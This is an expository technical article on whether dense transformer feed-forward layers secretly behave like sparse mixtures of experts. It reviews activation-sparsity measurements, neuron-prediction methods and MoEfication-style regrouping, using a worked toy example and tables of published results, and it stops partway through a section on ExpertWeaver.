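# Can dense transformer feed-forward layers be approximated by sparse mixtures of experts?

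## Dense layers, expert layers and what the question asks

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. In a dense transformer, the feed-forward layer applies all its weights to every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token.

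Engineers choose between dense and sparse MoE layers before training. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proposes that the feed-forward layers of dense models learn to compute something close to what a sparse MoE layer would, even though they have no router. If so, a small computation accounts for what such a layer does to any one token, which would matter for understanding these models and for running them with less compute. Feed-forward layers can make up most of a model, and *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they hold 90% of the parameters in PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

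### The dense layer

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write a transformer block as two steps, leaving out normalisation:

u = Attention(h) + h

h′ = FFN(u) + u

Here h is the token's vector as it enters the block and FFN is the feed-forward layer. Because of the "+ u", the layer adds a correction to the vector rather than replacing it. The vectors that reach the layer depend on everything the model computed earlier, so they are far from random.

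Write x for the layer's input, a vector of d numbers. The basic feed-forward layer is

f(x) = A·σ(Bx)

where B is a matrix with one row per hidden unit, A is a matrix with one column per hidden unit, and σ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one row b of B together with the matching column a of A. The layer's output is the sum over all neurons of σ(b·x) times a. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GELU and Swish are smooth relatives of it.

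For example, take a toy layer with four neurons and d = 2. The rows of B are (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Neurons 1 and 2 contribute only to the first output coordinate, so their columns in A are both (1, 0). Neurons 3 and 4 contribute only to the second, so their columns are both (0, 1). Suppose real text produces only two inputs, p = (4, 1) and q = (1, 4). For p, the four products b·x are 4, 3, 1 and −3. ReLU changes the last to zero, so the output is (7, 1). For q, the values after ReLU are 1, 0, 4 and 3, so the output is (1, 7).

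Most current models use a gated version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input matrix with two, whose results the layer multiplies together number by number (the symbol ⊙):

f(x) = A·(Swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux), with Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z)

This design, called SwiGLU, gives each neuron two input vectors, one that sets the size of the gate and one that supplies the value. It uses three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in the test model, to keep parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, but the design spread. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among the models that use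 it.

### The expert layer

An MoE layer has m experts. Each is a small feed-forward network with its own matrices A_i and B_i and d_exp neurons, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights g_i(x) that depend on the input:

MoE(x) = g_1(x)·A_1σ(B_1x) + … + g_m(x)·A_mσ(B_mx)

Without further conditions all m experts may run on every input, and in many early mixtures of experts they did. Sparsity comes from requiring that at most k of the weights differ from zero. The usual way to get there is top-k linear routing. The router multiplies x by a matrix R with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score. It keeps the k highest scores, sets the others to minus infinity, and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one:

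g(x) = softmax(β · topk(Rx))

An expert with a score of minus infinity gets weight zero, so there is no need to compute its output. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring expert. At β = 0, all k chosen experts get equal weight.

The toy layer is easy to convert into two experts. One expert contains neurons 1 and 2, and the other contains neurons 3 and 4. R is the identity matrix, so the scores are the two coordinates of x. With k = 1, the router picks the first expert for p and the second for q. The outputs are (7, 0) and (0, 7), whereas the dense layer gave (7, 1) and (1, 7).

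A model with sparse routing has two parameter counts. The total count includes every expert the model stores, and the active count includes only the parameters one token uses. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on language models, gives the example of a dense feed-forward layer with P parameters. An MoE layer with eight experts of that size stores about 8P parameters and, with two experts active, uses about 2P per token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, surveys published models and finds a trend towards more total parameters per active parameter. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, activates 2 of 8 experts in each layer and about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from 2026, activates 16 of 896 routed experts and about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

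Kimi K3 also has two shared experts, which run for every token alongside the routed ones. Dai and colleagues introduced theirs to hold common knowledge that several routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. Because a shared expert always runs, all of its neurons count as active. In the toy layer, neurons 1 and 3 could form a shared expert, with neurons 2 and 4 each forming a routed expert. The router then picks neuron 2 for p and neuron 4 for q, and the outputs match the dense layer's exactly, but with three active neurons instead of the two in the earlier split.

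Raschka warns that an expert need not become a clean specialist in mathematics or grammar, and the formulas don't require it to. An expert can be as small as a single neuron, which is the case when d_exp = 1.

### The hypothesis and its neighbours

Boix-Adsera's hypothesis is that in a pretrained transformer "the dense MLP layers can be well-approximated by sparsely-activating MoE layers". The paper's introduction adds that the MoE layer should have far fewer active parameters than the original. Approximation has an exact meaning here. Let D be the distribution of the vectors that actually arrive at the layer when the model reads text. An MoE layer approximates f to within ε if

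the average of ‖f(x) − MoE(x)‖² over x drawn from D is at most ε.

The bars denote the length of a vector, so this is the expected squared error. To compare layers, Boix-Adsera divides this error by the variance of the layer's output and reports the result as the unexplained variance. In the toy example, the two-expert version is off by 1 in one coordinate on each input, so its squared error is 1. The dense outputs (7, 1) and (1, 7) are each a squared distance of 18 from their mean, (4, 4), so the variance is 18 and the unexplained variance is 1/18, or about 5.6%.

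The definition sets no threshold for how small ε must be for the layer to be approximated "well". It also sets no limit on m, so the approximating layer may store far more neurons than the original as long as few are active at once. Whether the approximation succeeds depends heavily on the choice of D. For the input (4, 4), which text never produces, the dense toy layer outputs (4, 4), while the two-expert version outputs (4, 0) or (0, 4), depending on which expert the router picks, and loses half the squared length of the output.

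People use the phrase "dense models are secretly mixtures of experts" for more than one claim. The regrouping claim is that a layer's own neurons fall into groups, and that the layer needs only a few of these groups for any given token. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this claim in *ExpertWeaver*. Without changing any weights, they sort the neurons of a trained SwiGLU layer into a shared expert, made of neurons active on all kinds of task, and routed experts, each made of neurons that tend to be active on the same tasks.

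The imitation claim is the weaker claim that some sparse layer, with its own weights, can reproduce the dense layer's outputs. Boix-Adsera tested it by training new MoE layers to copy existing dense ones. If regrouping works then imitation works too, because a regrouped layer is itself an MoE layer. (If the router gives each of its k experts the weight 1/k, multiplying every A_i by k corrects for this.) But successful imitation does not imply that regrouping works. With the same router as before, two new single-neuron experts can reproduce the toy layer's outputs for p and q exactly, using one active neuron for each input. One expert computes ReLU(x₁/4) and multiplies it by (7, 1), and the other computes ReLU(x₂/4) and multiplies it by (1, 7). Neither neuron exists in the original layer.

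Whether transformers built with MoE layers from the start perform well is a separate question. By most accounts, they do. Dai and colleagues report that their 16-billion-parameter MoE model roughly matched the dense LLaMA2 7B with about 40% of the computation. Boix-Adsera explicitly, and rightly, distinguishes this claim from the hypothesis. The experts in such a model were trained with a router from the first step, and the model may do well simply because it stores more parameters for the same computation. Its success is therefore little evidence about what happens inside a model that never had a router. Boix-Adsera also argues in the opposite direction that hidden experts in dense layers would help explain why MoE layers replace them so well, but this argument assumes the hypothesis and so cannot support it.

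The distinction is less clear when researchers split a dense model into experts and then continue training it, as Zhao and colleagues also do in a separate set of experiments. The more training follows the split, the less the results show about the original dense layer and the more they show about MoE models in general.

### Where the claim is trivially true

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore contributes the linear function (b·x) times a when b·x is positive, and nothing otherwise. The layer is the sum of its neurons, so it has the form of an MoE layer with one linear expert per neuron and gates that are 0 or 1. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) states a theorem of this kind for ReLU networks of any depth. Conversely, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) rewrites an MoE layer as a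 sum over single neurons, each scaled by the gate of its expert.

So every ReLU layer "is" a mixture of experts, even an untrained one with random weights. Because this is true of all layers, it is not a discovery about trained ones. It also doesn't imply that few neurons switch on, and in the toy layer three of the four do on each input. Nor does it save much computation, because a neuron's switch is the sign of b·x, and finding all the signs requires computing all of Bx, which is half the layer. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* acknowledges a related problem, which is that the gates themselves contain a ReLU and are therefore hard to interpret or analyse.

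Even this identity fails in the models people use now, because Swish does not cut off at zero. With Swish in place of ReLU, neuron 4 of the toy layer would output Swish(−3), about −0.14, on p, and leaving it out would cause a small error. Calling a SwiGLU neuron "off" therefore requires choosing a threshold.

Another trivial reading of the question treats larger blocks of neurons as the experts. Tao and colleagues show that splitting a SwiGLU layer into groups of neurons, in any way, leaves its output unchanged if the groups are summed with weight 1. They use this to argue that several ungated shared experts are equivalent to one wide one. The same result means that dividing a dense layer into experts is no evidence that a sparse mixture can approximate it. The experts become distinct when their weights vary with the input, and the claim becomes substantive when most of those weights can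 be zero. Even then, a shared expert as wide as the original layer would make the claim trivial, because it could reproduce the layer exactly.

### What a substantive "yes" needs

Four conditions rule out trivial answers to the question: few neurons are active, the selector uses less computation than the layer, the error is small on real inputs, and the model behaves as before when the sparse layer replaces the dense one. The versions of the toy layer show how meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. The computation figures below count one multiplication for each weight used on p or q, including the router's four weights.

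| Version of the toy layer | Neurons evaluated | Multiplications | Squared error on p and q | Squared error at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense, skipping neurons that turn out to be zero | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Own neurons in two experts, one active | 2 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 shared, 2 or 4 routed | 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two new single-neuron experts, one active | 1 | 8 | 0 | 18 |

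Whether a sparse layer's number of active neurons counts as small depends on the comparison. If it activates half the neurons of the original layer, a dense layer half the original's size might do equally well. Boix-Adsera therefore trains small dense layers on the same copying task and tests whether a sparse layer does better with the same number of active neurons. This is a fair baseline, though it doesn't account for the router.

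In the toy layer, the router cancels half of what the two-expert version saves, and the version with a shared expert saves nothing. In real layers, the router is relatively small if the experts are large. A router has m × d weights, and a basic feed-forward layer with equal input and output size has 2 × d × (number of neurons), so for 64 experts cut from 4,096 neurons the router adds less than 1%. With one neuron per expert it adds 50%, and with more than twice as many experts as the original layer had neurons, the router alone is bigger than the layer. Boix-Adsera, who trains layers with up to 100,000 single-neuron experts, shrinks the router by writing R as the product of two thin matrices, which reduces its weights from m × d to d_proj × (m + d), where d_proj is the width in the middle. These counts leave out the time spent finding the top k and fetching weights scattered across memory,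 which is why Zhao and colleagues consider single-neuron experts impractical on real hardware.

The error has to be small on vectors that come from the model's own input distribution and were not used in the fitting. The last row of the table shows why the second condition matters. The two new neurons are perfect on p and q because there are only two inputs to get right, but they do worse than the regrouped neurons at (4, 4). With enough experts, a sparse layer could memorise its training inputs in the same way, so Boix-Adsera measures the error on about 200,000 separate test vectors.

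Even a small approximation error can hurt the model's performance. Suppose a later layer in the toy model checks only whether the second output coordinate is above zero. The two-expert version turns (7, 1) into (7, 0), so the check fails even though 94% of the variance is preserved. A large error can also be harmless if it falls in directions that nothing later in the model uses. Only running the model with the sparse layer in place can show how much the error matters. Boix-Adsera reports unexplained variance for one layer at a time and no scores for the whole model.

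In a preliminary experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept only the half of the neurons with the largest gate values for each token. The average score over five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2 for LLaMA3-8B and from 75.2 to 72.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. The drop is modest, but ranking the gate values requires computing all of them. This takes one of the layer's three matrices in full, so dropping half the neurons saves at most a third of the multiplications.

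## How many neurons a feed-forward layer uses per token

On each of its two inputs, the toy layer had one silent neuron out of four. In trained transformers with ReLU layers, the share of silent neurons is far larger. Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's neurons that output zero for a token, averaged over many tokens, so a layer with 90% activation sparsity has an average of 10% of its neurons active per token. Measuring it requires only counting zeros, without a router or retraining, which makes it the easiest evidence of sparse computation to collect.

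### Exact zeros in ReLU layers

Li, You and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early count in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They called a neuron active when σ(b·x) was above zero, and they trained T5-Base, a text model with 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, to fill gaps in web text. Before training, about half the neurons were active, because random weights give roughly as many positive products as negative ones. After training, an average of 2.7% were active for each token, or about 83 per layer. The share ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

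Activations were also sparse in the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image model, where 6.3% of neurons were active on average. ViT normally uses GELU, which produces no exact zeros, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to count the active neurons. This barely changed the model's accuracy (47.58% with ReLU, 47.78% with GELU).

A low average could also arise if a few neurons were always on and the rest were dead. The layer would then be equivalent to a smaller dense layer, and a router would be useless. Li and colleagues checked this by recording every neuron in T5's first layer over 409,600 token positions. None was dead. A few were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of the inputs. Different tokens therefore use different neurons, as any mixture of experts requires.

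Larger models activated a smaller percentage of their neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active. Making the layers wider also lowered the percentage but raised the number of active neurons. That number determines how many parameters a token uses, so a lower percentage does not mean less computation per token.

Recent ReLU models show the same pattern. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose layers square the output of ReLU, which leaves zeros unchanged. In a small GPT-style model with the same activation function, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

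### Sparsity without meaningful data

Li and colleagues used ViT to test whether few neurons are active because neurons specialise in pieces of the structure in text and images. When they removed structure by replacing all the image labels with random ones, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. The same was true when they kept the labels and replaced the images with random pixels.

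However, a large network can memorise random examples, and memorising might need specialised neurons. Li and colleagues therefore also generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to memorise. The first four layers became even sparser than in normal training. Some of the middle layers became denser, with about 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below the 50% in an untrained network.

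Li and colleagues suspect that the early steps of training are responsible, and they prove a theorem that points this way. Take a network that ends in a ReLU layer f, and suppose that its output vectors a_i are random, average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other, as is usual before training. Let the loss be ½‖f(x) − y‖² for some target y. For an active neuron i, the derivative of the loss with respect to b_i·x is

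a_i · (f(x) − y).

One of the terms in f(x) is the neuron's own contribution, (b_i·x)a_i. Averaging over the random output vectors removes every other term and leaves b_i·x times the average of ‖a_i‖². This is positive for any target, so gradient descent tends to push the active neurons towards zero. Intuitively, a random neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to reduce that noise. Li and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on.

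The theorem covers only the start of training, because the output vectors soon depend on the targets. It predicts the direction in which training initially pushes the share of active neurons, but not the level at which the share settles. In T5, the share kept falling for a while and then levelled off.

If a network trained on pure noise leaves 80% or more of its neurons off, then finding 90% off in a language model is weak evidence that its neurons form meaningful experts. The fair baseline is a network trained on noise, not an untrained one. Real data does seem to matter, since the middle layers were sparser with it than with noise, but that difference is much smaller than the drop from the untrained network's 50%. The controls are also limited because Li and colleagues ran them only on image models. They don't count against Boix-Adsera's hypothesis as he states it, because it requires only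 that the experts approximate the layer, not that they be meaningful.

### Small values in gated layers

In the gated layers of current models, Swish gives a small negative number where ReLU would give zero, as it did for neuron 4 of the toy layer. GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, does the same. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a graded sparsity in which small inputs are "attenuated rather than eliminated". If only neurons with an output of exactly zero were counted as inactive, every neuron would therefore count as active on every token.

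Sparsity in these layers has to be approximate, and measuring it requires deciding which values are small enough to drop and how much performance loss is acceptable. Any published sparsity percentage is therefore one point on a curve that relates neurons dropped to performance lost.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, choose the cutoff in a way that allows comparison between models. They keep the largest entries of a vector until their absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the entries have sizes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, then p = 0.85 keeps the first three and drops 40% of the entries. They apply the same p in all layers and test the model on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps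 at least 99% of its original accuracy.

Several vectors in a gated layer can be pruned: the input x, the gate Swish(Gx), the value Ux, and the intermediate vector, the product of gate and value. In all 13 pretrained models that Szatkowski and colleagues tested, the intermediate vector tolerated the most pruning. The table gives some of their results. The number of neurons kept is calculated from the layer's width and the critical sparsity of the pretrained model's intermediate vector.

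| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, gate (pretrained) | Critical sparsity, intermediate (pretrained) | Critical sparsity, intermediate (instruction-tuned) | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 22.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 53.0% | 74.1% | 84.1% | 5,600 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 8,192 | 26.5% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 4,600 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 14,336 | 28.0% | 51.9% | 62.0% | 6,900 |
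| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 17.2% | 46.5% | 43.9% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11,008 | 39.6% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 40.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% | 9,500 |

These layers are much less sparse than T5's. Half to three quarters of their neurons can be skipped for each token, which still leaves thousands active. Larger models tend to tolerate skipping a larger share, but there are exceptions, such as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which tolerates more than the one ten times its size. As in T5, the larger model of a family usually keeps a smaller share of its neurons but more neurons in total.

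Training matters as well as size. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the tolerance of the larger Gemma and LLaMA models by about ten percentage points but had no consistent effect on the Qwen models. It is also unclear whether size causes the trend. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Luo and colleagues reporting that sparsity varies with the amount of training data and hardly depends on model size.

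The intermediate vector does best because the layer's output is the sum over neurons of s_i times a_i, where s_i is the neuron's entry in the intermediate vector and a_i is its output weight vector. The size of s_i is therefore an almost direct measure of how much the neuron contributes. A gate value alone can mislead, because a small gate may multiply a large value. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed the intermediate vector exactly and then kept only its largest entries. With 70% of the neurons dropped, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried.

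They attribute this robustness to the distribution of the entries, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, close to a Laplace distribution. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of entries account for about 88% of the total squared size, compared with 78% in a normal distribution, so much of this concentration would occur even if the entries were normally distributed. Squared size is also only a rough guide to the error in the output, since each entry multiplies a different output vector.

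The number of neurons a layer seems to need can depend heavily on what loss in performance is tolerated. When Liu, Chen and colleagues cut 40% of the feed-forward computation in Gemma-3-12B with a practical version of their method, the model's average score on six benchmarks fell only from 77.9 to 77.6, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 36.0, which means it became much worse at predicting text. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks, so a threshold tuned on one kind of text may not suit another.

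### Predicting the active neurons

Computing the intermediate vector exactly requires both Gx and Ux, which take two thirds of the layer's work, so only the multiplication by the last matrix can be reduced. To save more, a system has to pick out the important neurons before computing them.

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to predict which neurons very large models need for each input. They used OPT, a family of ReLU models with up to 175 billion parameters. To check first that a small subset of neurons was enough, they ran each input through the model once, recorded which neurons made large contributions, and ran it again with only those neurons. The model's predictions were nearly the same with up to 95% of the feed-forward neurons left out.

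Then they trained a small two-layer network for each feed-forward layer to predict the important neurons from the layer's input. The predictions were right more than 99% of the time in the early layers and about 93% of the time in the last ones. Skipping 85% of the feed-forward neurons in the largest OPT model left accuracy essentially unchanged and raised perplexity on web text from 7.72 to 7.74. Picking neurons at random instead made the model much worse.

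This is a mixture of experts in which each of the layer's own neurons is an expert. The predictor is the router, although it is a small network rather than a single matrix, and the number of active experts can vary from token to token. The regrouping claim therefore holds for OPT in this limiting case, for the behaviour of the whole model as well as the error of one layer.

The router has to be both accurate and fast, and this was harder to achieve than finding the sparsity. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained predictors to select the neurons because the standard search tools they considered were too slow. Finding the neurons with the largest b·x is a nearest-neighbour search, which has fast standard solutions, but the two tools needed more than 4 and more than 10 milliseconds, while the entire feed-forward layer took 0.2. They also found that the choice of neurons depends on context. When they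 selected neurons using the token's original embedding, before attention had mixed in any surrounding words, the model lost accuracy even with only half of its parameters skipped.

The result did not carry over easily to other architectures. In BLOOM, another large model of that period, Liu, Wang and colleagues skipped only 30% of the feed-forward neurons, a difference they attributed to BLOOM's activation function. Liu, Chen and colleagues designed Prox for SwiGLU models, which pose the same difficulty. Prox roughly estimates the intermediate vector, using only the larger entries of x and copies of G and U stored at 4 bits per weight. It then computes the neurons with the largest estimates exactly and skips the rest. In Qwen3-8B, the estimate and the exact vector agreed on about 82% of the selected neurons.

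Since the estimate costs something, Prox has to drop more neurons than it saves in computation. To cut the layer's cost by 70% it drops about 77% of the neurons. The average benchmark scores show how far this can go:

| Model | Dense | 40% of cost saved | 60% saved | 70% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
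| Llama3-8B | 70.1 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 63.4 |

Saving 40% barely lowers scores on these benchmarks, but saving 70% lowers them noticeably, particularly in the smaller models. The scores also depend heavily on how the method ranks the neurons. In Qwen3-8B, an older method that ranks them by gate value alone scored 59.6 with 60% of the neurons dropped, whereas Prox scored 75.7 with 62% dropped. Zhao and colleagues' preliminary experiment, which kept the half of the neurons with the largest gate values, therefore probably understates how many neurons those models could do without.

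Tokens also differ in how many neurons they need. Prox uses a fixed threshold for each layer, not a fixed number of neurons, and the share of neurons it dropped in a typical layer ranged from about 64% for tokens that needed more to 81% for tokens that needed fewer. When Liu, Chen and colleagues forced every token to use the same number, the average score over eight comparisons fell by 1.8 points. An MoE layer with a fixed k has the same restriction, so even a good one may have to use too many neurons for some tokens and too few for others.

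Further training can make a model far sparser. Lomeli and colleagues replace Swish with a function that is zero for negative inputs, add a penalty on large activations and continue training, which brings exact sparsity to 90% with a small loss in quality. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports models trained for sparsity that average fewer than 30 active neurons per layer. These results show how sparse feed-forward layers can become when trained for sparsity, not how sparse they are in ordinary dense models. Sparsity alone also doesn't avoid computing the gate in full, which limits the saving to a factor of three. Lomeli and colleagues get past this limit by changing the architecture to give the gate a matrix that takes less compute.

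### Why few active neurons do not make experts

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured sparsity inside Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that activates 8 of 128 experts per token. The individual experts were themselves sparse, with higher critical sparsities than dense models, even though they weren't trained with a second router inside them. Feed-forward networks of any size apparently tend to develop sparse activations, so we can't tell from sparsity alone whether a layer contains hidden experts.

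Activation sparsity doesn't determine whether the active neurons come in groups. Suppose a T5-Base layer is split into 96 experts of 32 neurons each, and every neuron is active on 2.7% of tokens, independently of the others. An expert can be skipped only if all 32 of its neurons are off, which has a probability of 0.973³², or about 42%. On a typical token, the layer would therefore have to run 56 of the 96 experts to include every active neuron. If the neurons instead switched on and off in fixed blocks of 32, three experts would be enough at the same activation sparsity of 97.3%.

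## Splitting a layer's own neurons into experts

If a layer's neurons do switch on and off in blocks, it should be possible to find the blocks and skip the ones a token doesn't need. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this on the T5 models, whose ReLU layers are very sparse, in *MoEfication*, the paper that gave the approach its name. They left the layer's weights unchanged, so their experiment directly tests the regrouping claim.

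### How MoEfication works

The order in which a layer stores its neurons has no effect on its output. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Because σ acts on each entry separately, and because Pᵀ undoes P,

A·σ(Bx) = (APᵀ)·σ(PBx).

The neurons can therefore go in any order before they are split into m equal groups, and the output changes only when the layer skips some groups.

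Zhang and colleagues used groups of 32 neurons (d_exp = 32), which gave 64 to 512 groups per layer depending on the model. Smaller groups would have made routing take more computation, and larger ones would have contained more idle neurons. They formed the groups in two ways. The first is balanced k-means, which clusters neurons by their input vectors b into groups of equal size, on the assumption that neurons with similar input vectors respond to similar inputs.

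The second way uses recorded activations. It links every pair of neurons and weights each link by the product of the two neurons' values, summed over all inputs on which both are positive. A graph-partitioning algorithm then divides the neurons into equal-sized groups and tries to minimize the total weight of the links between groups. In the toy layer, the link between neurons 1 and 2 has weight 12 (4 × 3 on p and 0 on q), and so does the link between neurons 3 and 4. The link between 1 and 3 has weight 8, and the remaining three have weights 3, 3 and 0. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 cuts links with a total weight of 14, whereas either of the other pairings cuts at least 30. The algorithm would therefore find the two experts from the earlier example, as would k-means on the input vectors.

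The router is a small two-layer network that takes x and predicts the sum of the positive activations in each group. The layer runs the groups with the highest predictions and adds their outputs without scaling them. Training a router on nearly 500,000 recorded input vectors took several minutes per layer. In T5-Large, which has 4,096 neurons and 128 groups per layer, the router has less than 2% as many weights as the layer.

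Zhang and colleagues also tested "ground-truth selection", which computes the whole layer first and then keeps the groups with the largest actual activation sums. This saves no computation, but it separates the quality of the groups from the quality of the router. It isn't a strict upper limit on performance, because a group with large activations doesn't necessarily contribute most to the output.

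### Results on T5 and BERT

The tests used T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a task before the split. The three main tasks were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). With 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters active, the models kept over 95% of their performance. Larger models needed a smaller active share. The largest T5 kept nearly 98% of its performance on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons active, while the smallest needed 30% to 40% for the same result.

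BERT-Large uses GELU, so Zhang and colleagues first replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps, which brought its loss close to the original. The model then needed 30% to 40% of its neurons to recover 97% of its performance.

These results were striking in 2021, but the models were small by current standards, relied on ReLU, and did one narrow task at a time. Fine-tuning also narrows the input distribution, so a layer that receives only film reviews may need fewer groups than the same layer in a model that handles any text.

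### The control with random groups

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also grouped neurons without using their weights or activations. They call this a random split, but they divided the neurons in their stored order. The difference shouldn't matter, because training doesn't treat neurons differently based on their position in the list. The table shows accuracy for T5-Large with 20% of the neurons active.

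| Groups | Selection | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense layers | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ground truth | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Learned router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Clustered input weights | Ground truth | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Clustered input weights | Learned router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation graph | Ground truth | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
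| Co-activation graph | Learned router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

Random groups score within two points of the best groups on every task with ground-truth selection, but 1 to 4 points below them with the learned router. Most of the main result therefore doesn't depend on finding the right groups, and good groups help mainly because they are easier to predict.

A simple calculation, which is not in *MoEfication*, helps explain why random groups do so well. Suppose each of 4,096 neurons has a 4% chance of being active for a token, independently of the others. On average, about 164 neurons are then active, or 1.3 per group of 32. By chance, about 27% of the groups have no active neurons and about 13% have three or more. The fifth of the groups with the most active neurons hold about 46% of all the active neurons. In the T5-Large models in the table, only 2.0% to 2.5% of neurons were active on average,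 and at 2.5% the top fifth would hold about 56%. Active neurons also differ in strength, so choosing groups by their summed activation captures an even larger share of the total activation.

So the model with random groups probably lost a large part of its active neurons and still scored well, which suggests that the tasks were not a strict test. A classifier can give the right label even when its layers' outputs have changed considerably. In one stricter test, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model the size of T5-Small on Wikipedia text and measured how well it filled in missing words. With half of the groups active, its loss rose from 2.88 to 3.02, or to 2.95 with ground-truth selection. A rise of 0.14 means about 15% higher perplexity, a substantial increase for skipping only half of the neurons, though a model this small may be less sparse than T5-Large.

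A cruder router that Zhang and colleagues included as a baseline provides better evidence for structure. It picks one neuron at random to represent each group and scores the group by how closely that neuron's input vector matches x. With co-activation groups, accuracy was 85.3 on SST-2, 68.5 on MNLI and 54.7 on RACE. With random groups, it fell to 65.9, 36.3 and 29.2, the last two barely above guessing. One can therefore infer a good deal about the other 31 neurons in a co-activation group from a single neuron, but almost nothing about those in a random group.

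However, this could simply reflect how often neurons are active, which varies widely. The co-activation graph gives heavy links to any two frequently active neurons, whether or not they respond to the same things. Two independent neurons each active on half of the inputs are active together on a quarter of them, while two each active on 1% are active together on only one input in 10,000. The partition will therefore tend to group frequently active neurons together, and a router can do well by always choosing those groups. A comparison with random groups doesn't control for this. A better control would be to group neurons by frequency alone and see how much of the advantage remains.

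### Groups used often and groups used rarely

The routing in the converted models partly fits this worry. Zhang and colleagues counted how often T5-Small chose each of the 64 groups in its encoder layers on SST-2 when 20% of the groups were active. Some groups ran on more than 80% of the inputs and others on fewer than 10%, whereas with even use each would have run on 20%.

They also compared the inputs that activated different groups in the last encoder layer. Inputs that activated the same rarely used group were much more similar to each other than to inputs that activated other groups. For the most-used groups there was hardly any such difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer has some general experts and some that handle specific inputs. The similarity result suggests that the rarely used groups differ in more than how often they activate, because we wouldn't expect a group's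 inputs to be similar just because it activates rarely. It doesn't show whether the groups have functions a person could name.

A group that runs on over 80% of inputs is nearly a shared expert. It takes up part of the active budget on almost every token, which leaves fewer places for groups that the router selects based on the input. Later conversion methods separate shared and routed experts from the start.

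### ExpertWeaver and the gates of SwiGLU models

SwiGLU layers have no exact zeros, so methods that count active neurons need another measure. ExpertWeaver, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses the gate values. It runs the model on five examples from each of more than 40 language tasks and averages each neuron's gate value over the tokens of each example. This gives each neuron a profile, a list with one number per example.

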